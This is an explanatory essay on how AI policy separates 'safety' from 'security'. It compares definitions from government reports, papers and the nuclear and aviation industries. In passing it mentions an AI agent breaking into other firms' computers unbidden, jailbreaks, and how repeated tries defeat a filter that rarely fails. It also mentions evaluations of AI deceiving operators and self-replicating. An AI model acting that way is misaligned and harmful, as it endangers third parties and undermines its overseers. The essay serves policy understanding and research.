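# Safety and security as distinct words in AI policy

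## Two words and the harms they are meant to sort

Governments, companies and researchers discuss the harm that artificial intelligence can do mainly under two headings, AI safety and AI security. Writers in English disagree on how the two relate. Some treat them as opposites. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack, and complain that technical and policy people often use the words as synonyms. Others place security under safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, defines a company's "Frontier AI Safety Framework" as a set of protocols that specify the "safety or security measures" the company will take once its systems reach certain thresholds.

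The names of public bodies do little to clarify how the two words differ. UK AISI, the British government's research body on advanced AI, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It still describes its purpose as informing governments so that they can "keep the public safe", and its staff serve in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

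### Terms

Much of the dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems that companies build on them. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced now available. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. It adds that what counts as frontier also depends on a system's tools, permissions and operating environment. This matters most for AI agents, which use tools and take actions towards a goal with little or no human oversight, because a model that can run commands on a network can do harm that the same model in a chat window cannot.

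A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Misuse usually means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, but Lin and colleagues also include cases where a user innocently relies on a chatbot's bad medical advice. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing something its developers or users did not want. Bengio and colleagues also consider what particular communities and society as a whole want, so by their definition a system can be aligned with its owner and misaligned with nearly everyone else.

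A safeguard is a measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Misuse safeguards, which stop a model from helping with harmful requests, complicate definitions the most. They include refusals that developers train into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model ignore its safeguards.

### Five test cases

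Definitions of safety and security tend to look fine until someone applies them to a particular harm. Five harms, which go by letter from here on, pull the definitions apart:

- (a) A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug.
- (b) A person gets a model to help with building a weapon.
- (c) Thieves copy a model's weights.
- (d) An AI agent breaks into another firm's computers though nobody told it to.
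- (e) A hiring tool works exactly as its makers built it and screens out one group of applicants.

Cases (a) and (c) are easy to sort. Lin and colleagues use wrong medical advice as an example of a safety problem and model theft as an example of a security problem, and few people would disagree with either. Experts interviewed for Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* in February 2025 all agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks and data breaches, but they agreed much less about safety. Some wanted it to mean that a model works reliably, as when a self-driving car stops at a red light, while others wanted it to include deepfakes, biased decisions and jailbreaks as well.

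Even case (c) can quickly become case (b), because a thief with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and account checks. Anyone defining safety and security therefore has to decide whether the attack on the system and the resulting danger to everyone else are one problem or two.

In case (b) somebody means harm, which suggests a security problem. But the person does not have to attack the model. If it answers the question, nobody has broken into anything, and the eventual victims are people who have never used an AI system. One of the harder questions in the subject is whether the classification changes when the person needs a jailbreak to get the help.

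Case (d) is a break-in with no human intruder. It has the most direct precedent of the cases, since the reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes 2026 news reports of AI from Google and from Meta hacking other companies. The vocabulary of computer crime fits it badly. Bengio and colleagues define hacking as exploiting weaknesses in a system, for instance to gain unauthorised access, and the agent plainly does that. But they define a cyberattack as a *malicious* attempt to gain access, so the agent's break-in is a cyberattack only if an AI system can have malice.

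In case (e), unlike the others, nothing goes wrong, at least from the makers' point of view. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system failing to operate as its developer or user intended, and this tool operates as intended. Nobody has to mean harm either, since the makers may never have looked at who gets screened out. A scheme that recognises only accidents and attacks will have trouble classifying this case, even though the rejected applicants are still harmed.

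### The words in ordinary English

Everyday English only partly follows the distinction that Lin and colleagues want. Safety usually goes with helmets, seat belts and wet floors, and security with guards, locks and passwords, but exceptions are just as ordinary. A safe is a box that keeps valuables from thieves, and a sailor secures a hatch against the weather. Job security involves no attacker, and many American cities run their police from a department of public safety. Food safety is about contamination, while food security is about having enough to eat. Technical vocabulary is no more consistent. Bengio and colleagues define biosecurity as protection from harmful toxins and pathogens "whether naturally occurring or intentionally introduced", which makes protection from an ordinary epidemic a security matter.

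In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2016) studied how people use the nouns "risk", "safety" and "security" and the adjectives "risky", "safe" and "secure". Boholm's later doctoral thesis, *Risk, language and discourse*, which includes the study, identifies the material as the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large electronic collection of American speech and writing. For each word, the researchers drew up what they call a behavioral profile by coding its lexical contexts (roughly, the words around it) and its grammatical contexts (the constructions it appears in). They compared the profiles because words with the same meaning should appear in the same contexts. In an invented example, "safety" and "security" both fit the phrase "the ... of passengers", but a security guard is a person, while a safety guard is a protective part on a machine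 such as a saw.

The profiles partly overlapped, and the thesis describes "safety" and "security" as partial synonyms, both opposed to "risk". Boholm and colleagues then compared this with the distinctions that specialists draw. The most common distinction is based on intention, which Jore (2019), in *The conceptual and scientific demarcation of security in contrast to safety*, observes that academic definitions often use to separate the two words. Boholm and colleagues found that everyday usage only partially confirms the specialists' distinctions. They also found that the nouns, and the adjectives "safe" and "secure", have so many widely used senses that a single unified definition would be extremely difficult.

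They also found that people frequently use the adjectives in the comparative ("safer", "more secure"), which counts against treating safety or security as an all-or-nothing property. Bengio and colleagues define a safe AI system as one that is *unlikely* to cause harm, which fits this finding well enough. Another finding is that ordinary speakers mostly do not treat "risk" as a quantity, although specialists usually do. Bengio and colleagues define risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A minister who reads that the risk from a model is low may well understand something vaguer than the model's evaluators meant.

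The study covers only American English, and it describes general usage from before the current debate about AI. It also can't show which definition anyone ought to adopt, since lawyers and scientists often give common words special meanings, usually without trouble. But it does undermine the claim that one's own definition is simply what the word means. Someone who defines "security" as protection from attackers is building on one everyday meaning and excluding others, and readers who skip the definitions page will still have those other meanings in mind.

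The lack of standard opposites for "safety" and "security" in English makes the problem worse. Blokland and Reniers (2020), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, note that people grasp these words intuitively but fall into semantic debate as soon as they look closer, and they point to the missing opposites as one difficulty. In Google Scholar searches on 27 March 2018, they got about 3,450,000 hits for "safety" and 8,800 for "unsafety". For "security" they got 3,290,000, against 40,800 for "unsecurity" and 1,090,000 for "insecurity". Hit counts are a crude measure, and "insecurity" often means self-doubt. Still, an English speaker who wants to name the absence of safety has no common neutral noun, and will probably use "accident", "failure", "breach" or "attack". Most of those already imply a cause, so choosing one can classify the harm before anyone has argued for that classification.

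### What depends on the word

The choice of word can decide which office, law or budget a harm falls to. Lin and colleagues expect funders to divide their money between safety and security, and regulators to use different methods for each, with safety rules that require stress testing before release and security rules that require cybersecurity standards and incident response. In case (d), if the agent's break-in is a safety failure, the natural remedy is for the company that built the agent to test it better. If it is a security failure, attention shifts to the defences of the firm it broke into and to whoever handles intrusions. A harm can also drop out altogether. Axios reported the concern that a narrow reading of "safety" might leave out bias in AI decisions, which is case (e). Something similar has happened without any change of word. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 edition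 to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered, but it is still called a safety report. They say they want to complement other assessments that cover these concerns, so they were dividing the work and not judging bias to be harmless. Some people think the labels matter less. Chris Sestito, the chief executive of the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that policy up to that point had been "largely ineffective anyway", and he warned against sorting problems too rigidly into kinds. If he is right that policy has been ineffective, a harm loses little by falling under the wrong heading, though this becomes harder to maintain once the headings carry legal duties and money.

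Six views on how to use the words compete in AI policy:

- Keep them apart, either by cause (accidents are safety, attacks are security) or by target (safety protects the world from the system, security protects the system from the world).
- Use "safety" for any serious harm from AI, deliberate or accidental.
- Confine "safety" to what engineers mean by it, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment.
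- Lead with "security", in the sense of protecting a country and its citizens from threats that AI creates or strengthens.
- Use both words side by side, as in "safe, secure and trustworthy", a phrase common in American and international AI policy from 2023.
- Accept that neither word is enough, even when the two stand together.

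## The case for keeping the words apart: accident against attack

People who want to keep "safety" and "security" apart argue that the words refer to two kinds of problem, accidents and attacks, and that each needs its own tools, training and rules. Much of their evidence comes from industries that had to deal with both long before AI became a concern.

### Nuclear power and aviation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes standards and guidance on nuclear plants and radioactive materials, defines safety and security separately. IAEA (2022) uses "nuclear safety" for maintaining proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, so that workers, the public and the environment do not face undue radiation risks. "Nuclear security" means preventing, detecting and responding to "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" that involve radioactive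 material or related facilities and activities. A cooling pump breakdown is therefore a safety problem, while the theft of a radioactive source from a hospital is a security problem.

The agency's safety and security rules also developed separately. Its safety standards came out of four programmes, while its security guidance began in 1975 with a document on the physical protection of nuclear material. The agency added the full security vocabulary to its glossary only in the 2022 edition, and it acknowledges in the foreword that some differences in usage still need reconciling, particularly in security.

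*Establishing a sustainable regulatory framework for the security of radioactive sources* (Baciu, Stern and Zia, 2020) compares the agency's safety and security recommendations topic by topic. Checks on whether employees are trustworthy appear only in the security recommendations, and controls on the public's exposure to radiation appear only in the safety ones. Under both sets, licence applicants must submit documents, but the contents differ. The safety file describes how the applicant will monitor workers and maintain protective equipment, and the security file describes fences, key control and video cameras. The paper assumes from the start that safety and security reach the same goal in different ways, so its comparison can't prove that they do, though the concrete examples give the idea some support. The two sets also overlap. More than 55% of the main topics addressed to governments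 appear in both, mostly in similar but not identical form, and a single national register of radioactive sources serves both purposes.

The IAEA is more cautious about the distinction than people who cite it as a precedent tend to be. Its glossary notes that there is "not an exact distinction" between the general terms "safety" and "security". According to the note, security deals with intentional actions, while safety deals with harm from radiation "whatever the cause". On this reading, sabotage that releases radiation would be a matter of both security and safety, so safety covers more than accidents.

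Aviation has a clearer division of labour. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) class standards for aircraft facilities and procedures for operating the aircraft as safety, and passenger and cargo screening, reinforced cockpit doors and air police as security. Bieder and Pettersen Gould observe in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, a 2020 collection of essays on hazardous industries, that airport security screeners and safety staff have different training, use different technologies and work in completely different ways.

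Safety and security sometimes conflict, and Karanikas (2018) cites earlier researchers who gave the locked cockpit door as an example. A door that keeps out a hijacker can also keep out a crew member trying to help a collapsed pilot. An airline with separate words for the two dangers can at least state the conflict. If it recorded the door as an improvement in "protection", it might not notice that it had reduced one danger and increased the other.

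Secrecy is another practical reason for the separation. People who work on safety usually want to publish what went wrong so that others can avoid it, while people who work on security may have to keep the same kind of detail from attackers. Bieder and Pettersen Gould raise this as a difficulty for organisations that want to merge the two. Qi and colleagues report that when the United States considered sharing its nuclear safety and security techniques with other countries, it often found safety technology easier to transfer, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own systems. In AI, a company can probably publish the drug-dose errors in case (a) without much risk, but a detailed account of how thieves got the weights in case (c) could help other thieves if the vulnerability has not been fixed.

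Some evidence also suggests that rules written for safety leave out attackers. The US Food and Drug Administration already had risk-management rules for medical devices, yet Qi and colleagues report that in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. They found a similar imbalance in AI companies' own documents. A 2023 technical report by Touvron and colleagues on a large language model contained "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of the five referred to AI security. A word count is weak evidence of what engineers did, and the regulator's trouble might have come from a short checklist rather than the word "safety". But Qi and colleagues worry that researchers will ask for "AI safety" rules, meaning to include defence against attackers but not saying so, and that officials who are used to separating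 the words will write rules that omit it.

### Cause and target

The discussion so far has mostly separated the two words by "accident against attack", but Bieder and Pettersen Gould find that academic definitions mainly use two distinctions. The first is intention, which gives the cause test. Under this test, unintended harm belongs to safety and intended harm to security. The second is the direction of the harm, which gives the target test. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal about Chinese technical vocabulary, credits a concise version of the target test to Bloomfield and Rushby, for whom safety concerns a system's harmful effects on its environment and security concerns the environment's harmful effects on the system.

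People often move between these tests as if they were the same. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) separates them. It deals with the protection of critical infrastructure, where several engineering disciplines have to cooperate and a misunderstood word can waste time and money early in a design. As Karanikas explains, SEMA stands for System-Environment-Malicious-Accident, and the framework rests on two distinctions, system against environment and malicious against accidental. Together they form a grid that fits four of the five test cases and one extra case, a power cut that corrupts the file holding a model's weights.

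| | Nobody intends the harm | Somebody intends the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The system harms the world | Wrong drug dose (a), biased hiring tool (e). Both tests: safety | Help with a weapon (b). Cause test: security. Target test: safety |
| The world harms the system | Power cut corrupts the weights. Cause test: safety. Target test: security | Thieves copy the weights (c). Both tests: security |

The tests agree in the top-left and bottom-right cells, which is why cases (a) and (c) are easy to sort and probably why people confuse the tests. In the other two cells, "safety" and "security" have no definite meaning until someone chooses a test.

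The grid simplifies SEMA, which, as Bieder and Pettersen Gould point out, also covers a system's ability not to harm itself. An example of such harm would be a software agent deleting files it needs to run. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet mapped the definitions in use in the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks, rather than trying to establish one correct definition, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between the sectors. A telecoms engineer and a nuclear engineer may therefore agree that safety and security are different but disagree about which word to use for a given risk.

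Case (e) fits the top left cell, though it is neither an accident nor an attack, because the columns separate cases only by intention. If the hiring tool's makers did not mean to exclude anyone, the harm was unintended, and Lin and colleagues accordingly put inherent bias under safety. If the makers did want to exclude that group, the case moves into the right-hand column, and the cause test makes it a security problem, although the company has no attacker to defend against. The target test handles this better because it treats the case as a safety problem in both versions, since the tool harms the applicants either way.

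The target test can also be applied without knowing anyone's intent. When engineers find that a model's weights are corrupted, they may need weeks to learn whether the cause was a power cut or sabotage. Under the target test, they can call it a security matter on the first day because the system has been damaged. The cause test would require them to wait for the investigation.

Sometimes even a full investigation doesn't settle whether an incident was an accident or an attack. Qi and colleagues mention users who give an AI system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and they cite the failure of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in 2016. Such users are hardly enemies of the company, but they aren't using the product as intended. Blokland and Reniers, in their chapter of the same collection, offer one way to think about this, picturing each party's objectives as arrows. When the angle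 between two parties' arrows exceeds 90 degrees, one party can achieve its aims only at the other's expense, which they treat as the mark of a security situation. This makes opposition a matter of degree, though it's hard to see how anyone would measure the angle in practice.

The argument for the cause test is that attackers respond to defences. A backup copy of the weights is a good remedy for power cuts, but a saboteur might seek out the backup too. The power cut and the sabotage do the same damage to the same file, but they call for different precautions, so knowing what needs protecting isn't enough to know how to protect it. Lin and colleagues develop this argument.

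### The checksum and the forger

Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A secure system preserves confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody tampers with the data or the system) and availability (the system works when its users need it).

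In their account, a security problem has three parts: an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to do harm or gain something unauthorised, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. In case (c), the weights are the asset, the thieves are the adversary, and the vulnerability might be a badly protected server. Case (a) has no adversary. Lin and colleagues note that in safety the "adversary" is often complexity or uncertainty, but this is a metaphor, since neither involves an intent to do harm.

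People who want to keep the words apart illustrate the difference with a message sent over an unreliable line. Electrical noise may change some of the message, so the sender adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. In a simple version, the checksum is the sum of the digits. A sender who wants to pay 250 adds the checksum 7. If noise turns 250 into 270, the digits add up to 9, and the receiver knows something went wrong.

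Now suppose a forger intercepts the message and changes 250 to 950. She can add up the digits herself, so she changes the checksum from 7 to 14, and the receiver notices nothing wrong. To stop her, the sender needs a message authentication code, which works like a checksum except that calculating it requires a secret key that only the sender and receiver have. Without the key, the forger can still change the amount, but she can't calculate the matching code.

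A better checksum wouldn't stop a forger. The toy version misses some accidental errors too (250 could become 340, which also adds up to 7), while a good 32-bit checksum misses only about one in 4.3 billion randomly garbled messages. But it still accepts every message from a competent forger, because she calculates the correct checksum for her false message.

The example works less well in the other direction. An authentication code also detects noise, since a garbled message won't match its code, so the security tool does a good part of the safety tool's job. But it can't repair the message. Lin and colleagues include error-correcting codes among the safety tools, and these add enough redundancy for the receiver to reconstruct what the sender wrote. A receiver on a noisy line would want both, because a system that rejects every damaged message may deliver very few.

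Lin and colleagues draw the same conclusion about AI systems. A self-driving car can be safe in normal conditions and still be open to remote hacking, and a medical system can be well protected against data breaches and still give biased results. If one property can exist without the other, a regulator who has checked for only one still needs to check for the other. This seems to be the best reason for having two words, and it doesn't depend on old habits in the nuclear industry.

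However, their definitions are narrower than their stated principle. They say the primary distinction is between intentional and unintentional threats, which is the cause test. But the safety definition covers unintended harm caused *by the system*, and the security definition covers deliberate attacks *on the system*, so both include a target as well as a cause. Read strictly, the definitions cover only the top left and bottom right of the grid. The power cut falls outside both, because nobody attacked the system and the system harms nobody unless somebody goes on to use the damaged model. Case (b) also doesn't fit neatly into either definition, although Lin and colleagues assign deliberate misuse to security in their discussion.

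### Ordinary inputs and worst inputs

Lin and colleagues build on a framework that Qi and colleagues had published a year earlier. The earlier framework is less strict, since Qi and colleagues describe how specialists have usually approached safety and security and don't insist on a definition of either. They compare the two along four dimensions.

- Objectives of protection: safety work aims to prevent harm that a system causes, and security work aims to protect the system from attack. This is the target test, and they note that it is compatible with the definitions UK AISI used at the time.
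- Threat models: safety work has mostly dealt with accidents and faults, and security work with deliberate adversaries. This is the cause test, though they add that people working on safety increasingly have to consider adversaries too.
- Problem framing: safety specialists usually estimate how often things go wrong, and security specialists look for the worst that an opponent could do.
- Governance and liability: different institutions, budgets and legal questions have grown up around each. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for such research through a separate programme.

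The liability question is unsettled, but the distinction could matter in court. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company could be liable for harm from a model it released with no safeguards, but that if it had followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards, the attack might break the causal link between the company's conduct and the harm.

Problem framing is where the mathematics comes in. Let θ stand for everything a developer can adjust in a system, x for an input, and L(θ, x) for the loss, meaning how bad the result is when the system with those settings receives that input. In the usual framing of safety, inputs come from some fairly stable distribution D, which is the mixture of things that ordinary users and ordinary conditions produce. The developer tries to make the average loss as small as possible:

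$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)]$$

In the framing of security, somebody chooses the input in order to cause as much loss as possible. If S is the set of inputs that an attacker is able to produce, the developer tries to make the worst of them as harmless as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{x \in S} \; L(\theta, x)$$

A terrible result that almost never occurs barely affects an average-case assessment, but its rarity doesn't matter in a worst-case assessment if an attacker can find a way to cause it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a flaw that an accident would trigger one time in a million, but that an attacker who controls the route to it could exploit every time.

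A filter shows how quickly the two can come apart. Suppose that a filter on a model's output fails once in 10,000 tries, and that the tries are random and independent. For one ordinary user asking one question, that may be an acceptable risk. The probability of at least one failure in n tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

The chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% over 1,000 tries, about 63% over 10,000, and more than 99.99% over 100,000. A person with a script can easily make 100,000 tries, so a filter that rarely fails on any single question offers little protection against someone who needs only one failure and is willing to keep trying.

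These figures still overstate how well the filter works, because they are based on an attacker who guesses at random. A real attacker looks at which attempts nearly worked and makes more like them. If the filter always treats the same input in the same way, one success is enough, since the attacker can repeat it or give it to others. The developer can respond without improving the filter, for example by limiting the number of tries or closing suspicious accounts. But a developer who looks only at the average has no reason to consider these measures, because one failure in 10,000 looks like a good result.

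The two formulas can also lead to different choices of system. In an invented example, a model has a plain version and a hardened one. The plain version has an average loss of 1 on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can cause a loss of 100. The hardened version has an average loss of 3, and an attacker can cause a loss of at most 20. A developer who minimises average loss would release the plain version, and one who minimises worst-case loss would release the hardened one. If a law requires only that the model be "safe", it isn't clear which developer has complied.

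A method that improves security does not always improve safety, and the reverse is also true. Qi and colleagues cite research showing that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, makes the model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs. They also cite Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), which found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made an image classifier substantially more reliable on images with common kinds of corruption. One successful attack is often enough to discredit a method in security research, but a safety engineer would have had good reason to keep this defence.

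Qi and colleagues argue that policymakers treat watermarks, which are hidden patterns that help software recognise AI-generated text or images, as a security measure when they are a safety measure. A watermark is useful where nobody tries to remove it, but against somebody who does try, perfect detection may be impossible even in theory. Legislators make this mistake when they write rules that suit the first situation and expect them to work in the second.

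The formulas, though, describe two ways of thinking about risk that developed in different professions, and it would be a mistake to treat them as definitions. Engineers often plan for a worst case when no attacker is involved, as when they design a bridge for the heaviest storm they consider plausible, and insurers price burglary cover by averaging over many houses. Qi and colleagues themselves say that very rare accidents can surprise people who rely on past data. A careful person would probably use both ways of thinking for any system that could do serious damage, whatever its label.

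### Attacks that cause accidents, and flaws that invite attacks

Lin and colleagues themselves raise the objection that real incidents often involve both safety and security. An attacker who takes control of a self-driving car and makes it crash has committed a security breach and caused a safety failure. Conversely, a model that is too trusting has a safety flaw that an attacker can exploit to extract private information. A developer who corrects a safety flaw may also introduce a new vulnerability. If nearly every serious case involves both, it's fair to ask what the distinction is for.

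Lin and colleagues reply that safety and security depend on each other but can't replace each other. They compare an AI system to a building. A building with sound foundations can still be burgled, and a heavily fortified one is still dangerous if the wiring is faulty. The same device may need both kinds of attention. For example, a sprinkler system protects people from fire, but someone has to protect it from tampering. The researchers therefore want developers to manage safety and security together, with mixed teams and testing that looks for both kinds of problem, while keeping the concepts distinct.

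Qi and colleagues make the reply more precise by breaking an incident into stages. In the hijacked car, the attacker first compromises some property of the system that security was supposed to protect. The system then behaves abnormally and harms somebody, which safety was supposed to prevent. Each stage has its own label, and the two overlap because the first causes the second. This also explains why they call security a frequent precondition for safety.

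I find no contradiction in this, but it has a price.

Once the labels apply to stages of an incident, they no longer sort whole incidents, so a government still can't use them to decide which office should handle the hijacked car. The distinction works best for faults and defences. An engineer can usually tell whether a precaution guards against noise or against a forger, even when the incident that prompted it involved both.

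Specialists outside AI disagree about whether to separate safety and security even that much. In Bieder and Pettersen Gould's collection, the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that they are two sides of the same coin, and she extends methods from system safety engineering to cover both accidents and attacks. In another chapter, Brooks and Coole compare corporate security with occupational health and safety and find that the two professions are moving apart and share little specialist knowledge. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, take a position in between. They accept that safety engineering and cyber security have complementary aims but different techniques, risk assessment methods and cultures, and they try to settle the resulting conflicts through defence in depth, a principle both fields already use.

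Leveson argues against separate methods more than against separate words. An engineer could analyse accidents and attacks with one method and still record which of them a precaution addresses. The engineer would need to record this for a checksum, which can detect accidental corruption but not an attacker who changes the data and recomputes the checksum.

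## The case for "safety" as the word for every harm from AI

Leveson would analyse accidents and attacks with one method, and people who hold the broad view of safety also want one word for both. They use "AI safety" to mean preventing any serious harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, mainly because the cause makes little difference to the victim. Someone who dies because a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a drug (case a) is as badly off as someone killed by an enemy who got a poison recipe from the same chatbot (case b). Hospitals similarly treat a man who fell on a knife and a man who was stabbed in the same emergency department.

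The hospital comparison is limited, though. Both men need stitches, but preventing the first injury might take a handrail and preventing the second a police officer. So the case for the broad view is stronger if preventing accidents and preventing attacks also have something in common.

Accidental and deliberate harms from an AI model often have the same cause. In *What Is AI Safety?*, a philosophical defence of the broad view, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both come from the text used in their early training. A developer can reduce both by filtering that text or training the model to refuse. Testers can also look for both with the same kind of evaluation, without knowing whether the next user will be careless or malicious.

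There is also a practical argument for putting safety and security under one public body. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A government that has hired people for this work and negotiated access to companies' models can use both to test for other harms.

### From runaway machines to clumsy robots

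"AI safety" used to cover fewer harms. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) traces the field to a growing concern that AI systems could become capable of endangering humanity. The main fear was of the systems themselves, mostly ones that did not exist yet. The concern came partly from older ideas about a "technological singularity", a hypothetical point after which machines improve beyond human control, and partly from the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure. The field's prominent supporters included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but in 2021 it still had no conference of its own.

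Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, applied the term to systems that engineers were already building. They described their subject as accident risk, "often referred to as 'AI safety' in public discussions". They defined an accident as a case where a designer has some objective in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. They thought accidents could be discussed without invoking superintelligent machines, and that invoking them could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

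"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Its designer may give it the wrong objective. It might then knock over a vase because that is the quickest route, or cover a mess with something it can't see through because its score depends on seeing no mess. Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, as when the robot would have to ask people about every stray object before throwing it away. Even with the right objective, the robot can learn badly, for example by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet or by using office habits on a factory floor. None of these examples involves an attack on the robot or anyone who intends harm.

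Amodei and colleagues say they strongly support work on privacy, security and fairness, but that their paper discusses "another class of problem". But near the end they list privacy, fairness, security and abuse under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", and note that much of this work overlaps with the issue of accidents. The paper therefore uses "safety" mainly for accidents and once, in a heading, for something much wider.

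A footnote in the paper separates security from abuse. Security concerns attacks on a legitimate system, as when a criminal fools a face recognition system, while abuse concerns attacks by a system that an adversary controls, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" to break into websites. This distinction applies the target test to deliberate harm, and it puts case (b) under abuse because the model there is the attacker's tool, not the target.

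Later researchers found the accident framework incomplete even for accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real cases and looks for aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

### The British definition of 2023

By 2023, governments were using "safety" for deliberate harm too. Bengio and colleagues report that countries at the November AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England declared that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI. Those risks included misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. The declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, but as broader impacts of AI.

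The same month, the British government set out its plans for UK AISI in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The paper says "Both AI safety and security are in scope", without explaining the sentence there. The definitions at the end of the paper divide the two words differently from the cause test, under which the sentence would mean that the institute will study accidents and attacks.

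The government defines AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which "could be deliberate or accidental". These harms may be physical, psychological, social, economic or of other types, and may affect individuals, groups, organisations, nations or the whole world. The government defines AI security as protecting AI models and systems from attacks by malicious actors that could disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. It calls these working definitions and says that several of the key terms are disputed.

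This is the target test, and intention plays no part in its definition of safety. Cases (a), (b), (d) and (e) are safety problems because in each an AI system contributes to harm in the world. It doesn't matter whether the person in case (b) needed a jailbreak. Case (c) is a security problem, and anything the thieves later do with the model is a safety problem. The power cut that corrupts a model's weights still fits neither category. So even the official version of broad safety uses a second word, "security", for protecting the AI system itself.

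The government named four areas for the institute's early evaluations, and most of the test cases fit somewhere among them.

| Evaluation area | What the institute planned to examine | Closest test case |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help for malicious actors with cybercrime, chemistry, biology, disinformation or acquiring weapons | (b) |
| Societal impacts | Psychological and privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, effects on democracy | (e) |
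| System safety and security | How well safeguards work, including against people who break them or exploit poorly protected weights | (c), and (b) if the person uses a jailbreak |
| Loss of control | Abilities such as deceiving human operators, self-replication and adapting to attempts to intervene | (d) |

The paper by Amodei and colleagues was only about accidents, which are now one part of safety. The government uses the word "accidents" only in the last of the four areas. In the third, it does not try to separate safety from security. The institute's staff would attack a system to see whether its safeguards held, and the result would matter for both.

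The wrong drug dose in case (a) clearly falls under the government's definition of safety, but it has no obvious place in the table because none of the four areas includes ordinary factual mistakes. The government did expect the list of areas to grow. A hiring tool, as in case (e), is usually a narrow system, built for one task, and the institute would cover narrow systems only if they had high potential for harm.

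### Two editions, two definitions

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the same summit and also defines safety broadly, though its wording changed between editions. In the first full edition, Bengio (2025) defined a system's safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs, such as giving users dangerous information, "being used for nefarious purposes" or having costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues defined it as being "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions".

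Both definitions include deliberate and accidental harm, so the new one keeps the central idea of broad safety, but it improves on the 2025 wording in two ways. First, it refers to harm instead of harmful outputs, which better suits an agent that does damage by running commands. The 2025 wording seems to be about what a chatbot writes. Second, the new definition replaces "avoiding" with "unlikely", so a system can count as safe even though it might cause harm. The 2025 wording could suggest that a single harmful output made a system unsafe.

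The new definition may exclude case (e), however. The 2025 examples followed the words "such as", which left room for other kinds of harm, and that edition had a chapter on bias under risks from malfunctions. The phrase "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions" reads more like a complete list, and the hiring tool fits neither part of it. (The 2026 edition does keep a third class of risk, systemic risks, which its definition of safety leaves out.)

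Both editions define security identically, as being "resilient to technical interference", such as cyberattacks or leaks of the model's source code. The 2025 edition defines robustness, a related term, as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances. The 2026 edition adds that this includes withstanding deliberate attempts by malicious users to make the system act harmfully. Under the 2026 definition, a model that resists jailbreaks is behaving safely, even though the cause test would treat resisting an adversary as a security matter.

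### An argument about what the word should mean

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest argument for the broad meaning. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think that many researchers would agree if asked, but that these researchers often use the term more narrowly and treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. One of their examples is the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, but then described it as particularly concerned with threats to human survival.

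Their evidence that people accept the broad definition is weaker than it looks. Two of the definitions they cite, one from Amodei and colleagues and one from Georgetown University's research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, refer to *unintended* behaviour. Someone could accept either definition and still leave out the person seeking a weapon in case (b). But this barely weakens the paper's main argument, which is about the concept of AI safety that people ought to have.

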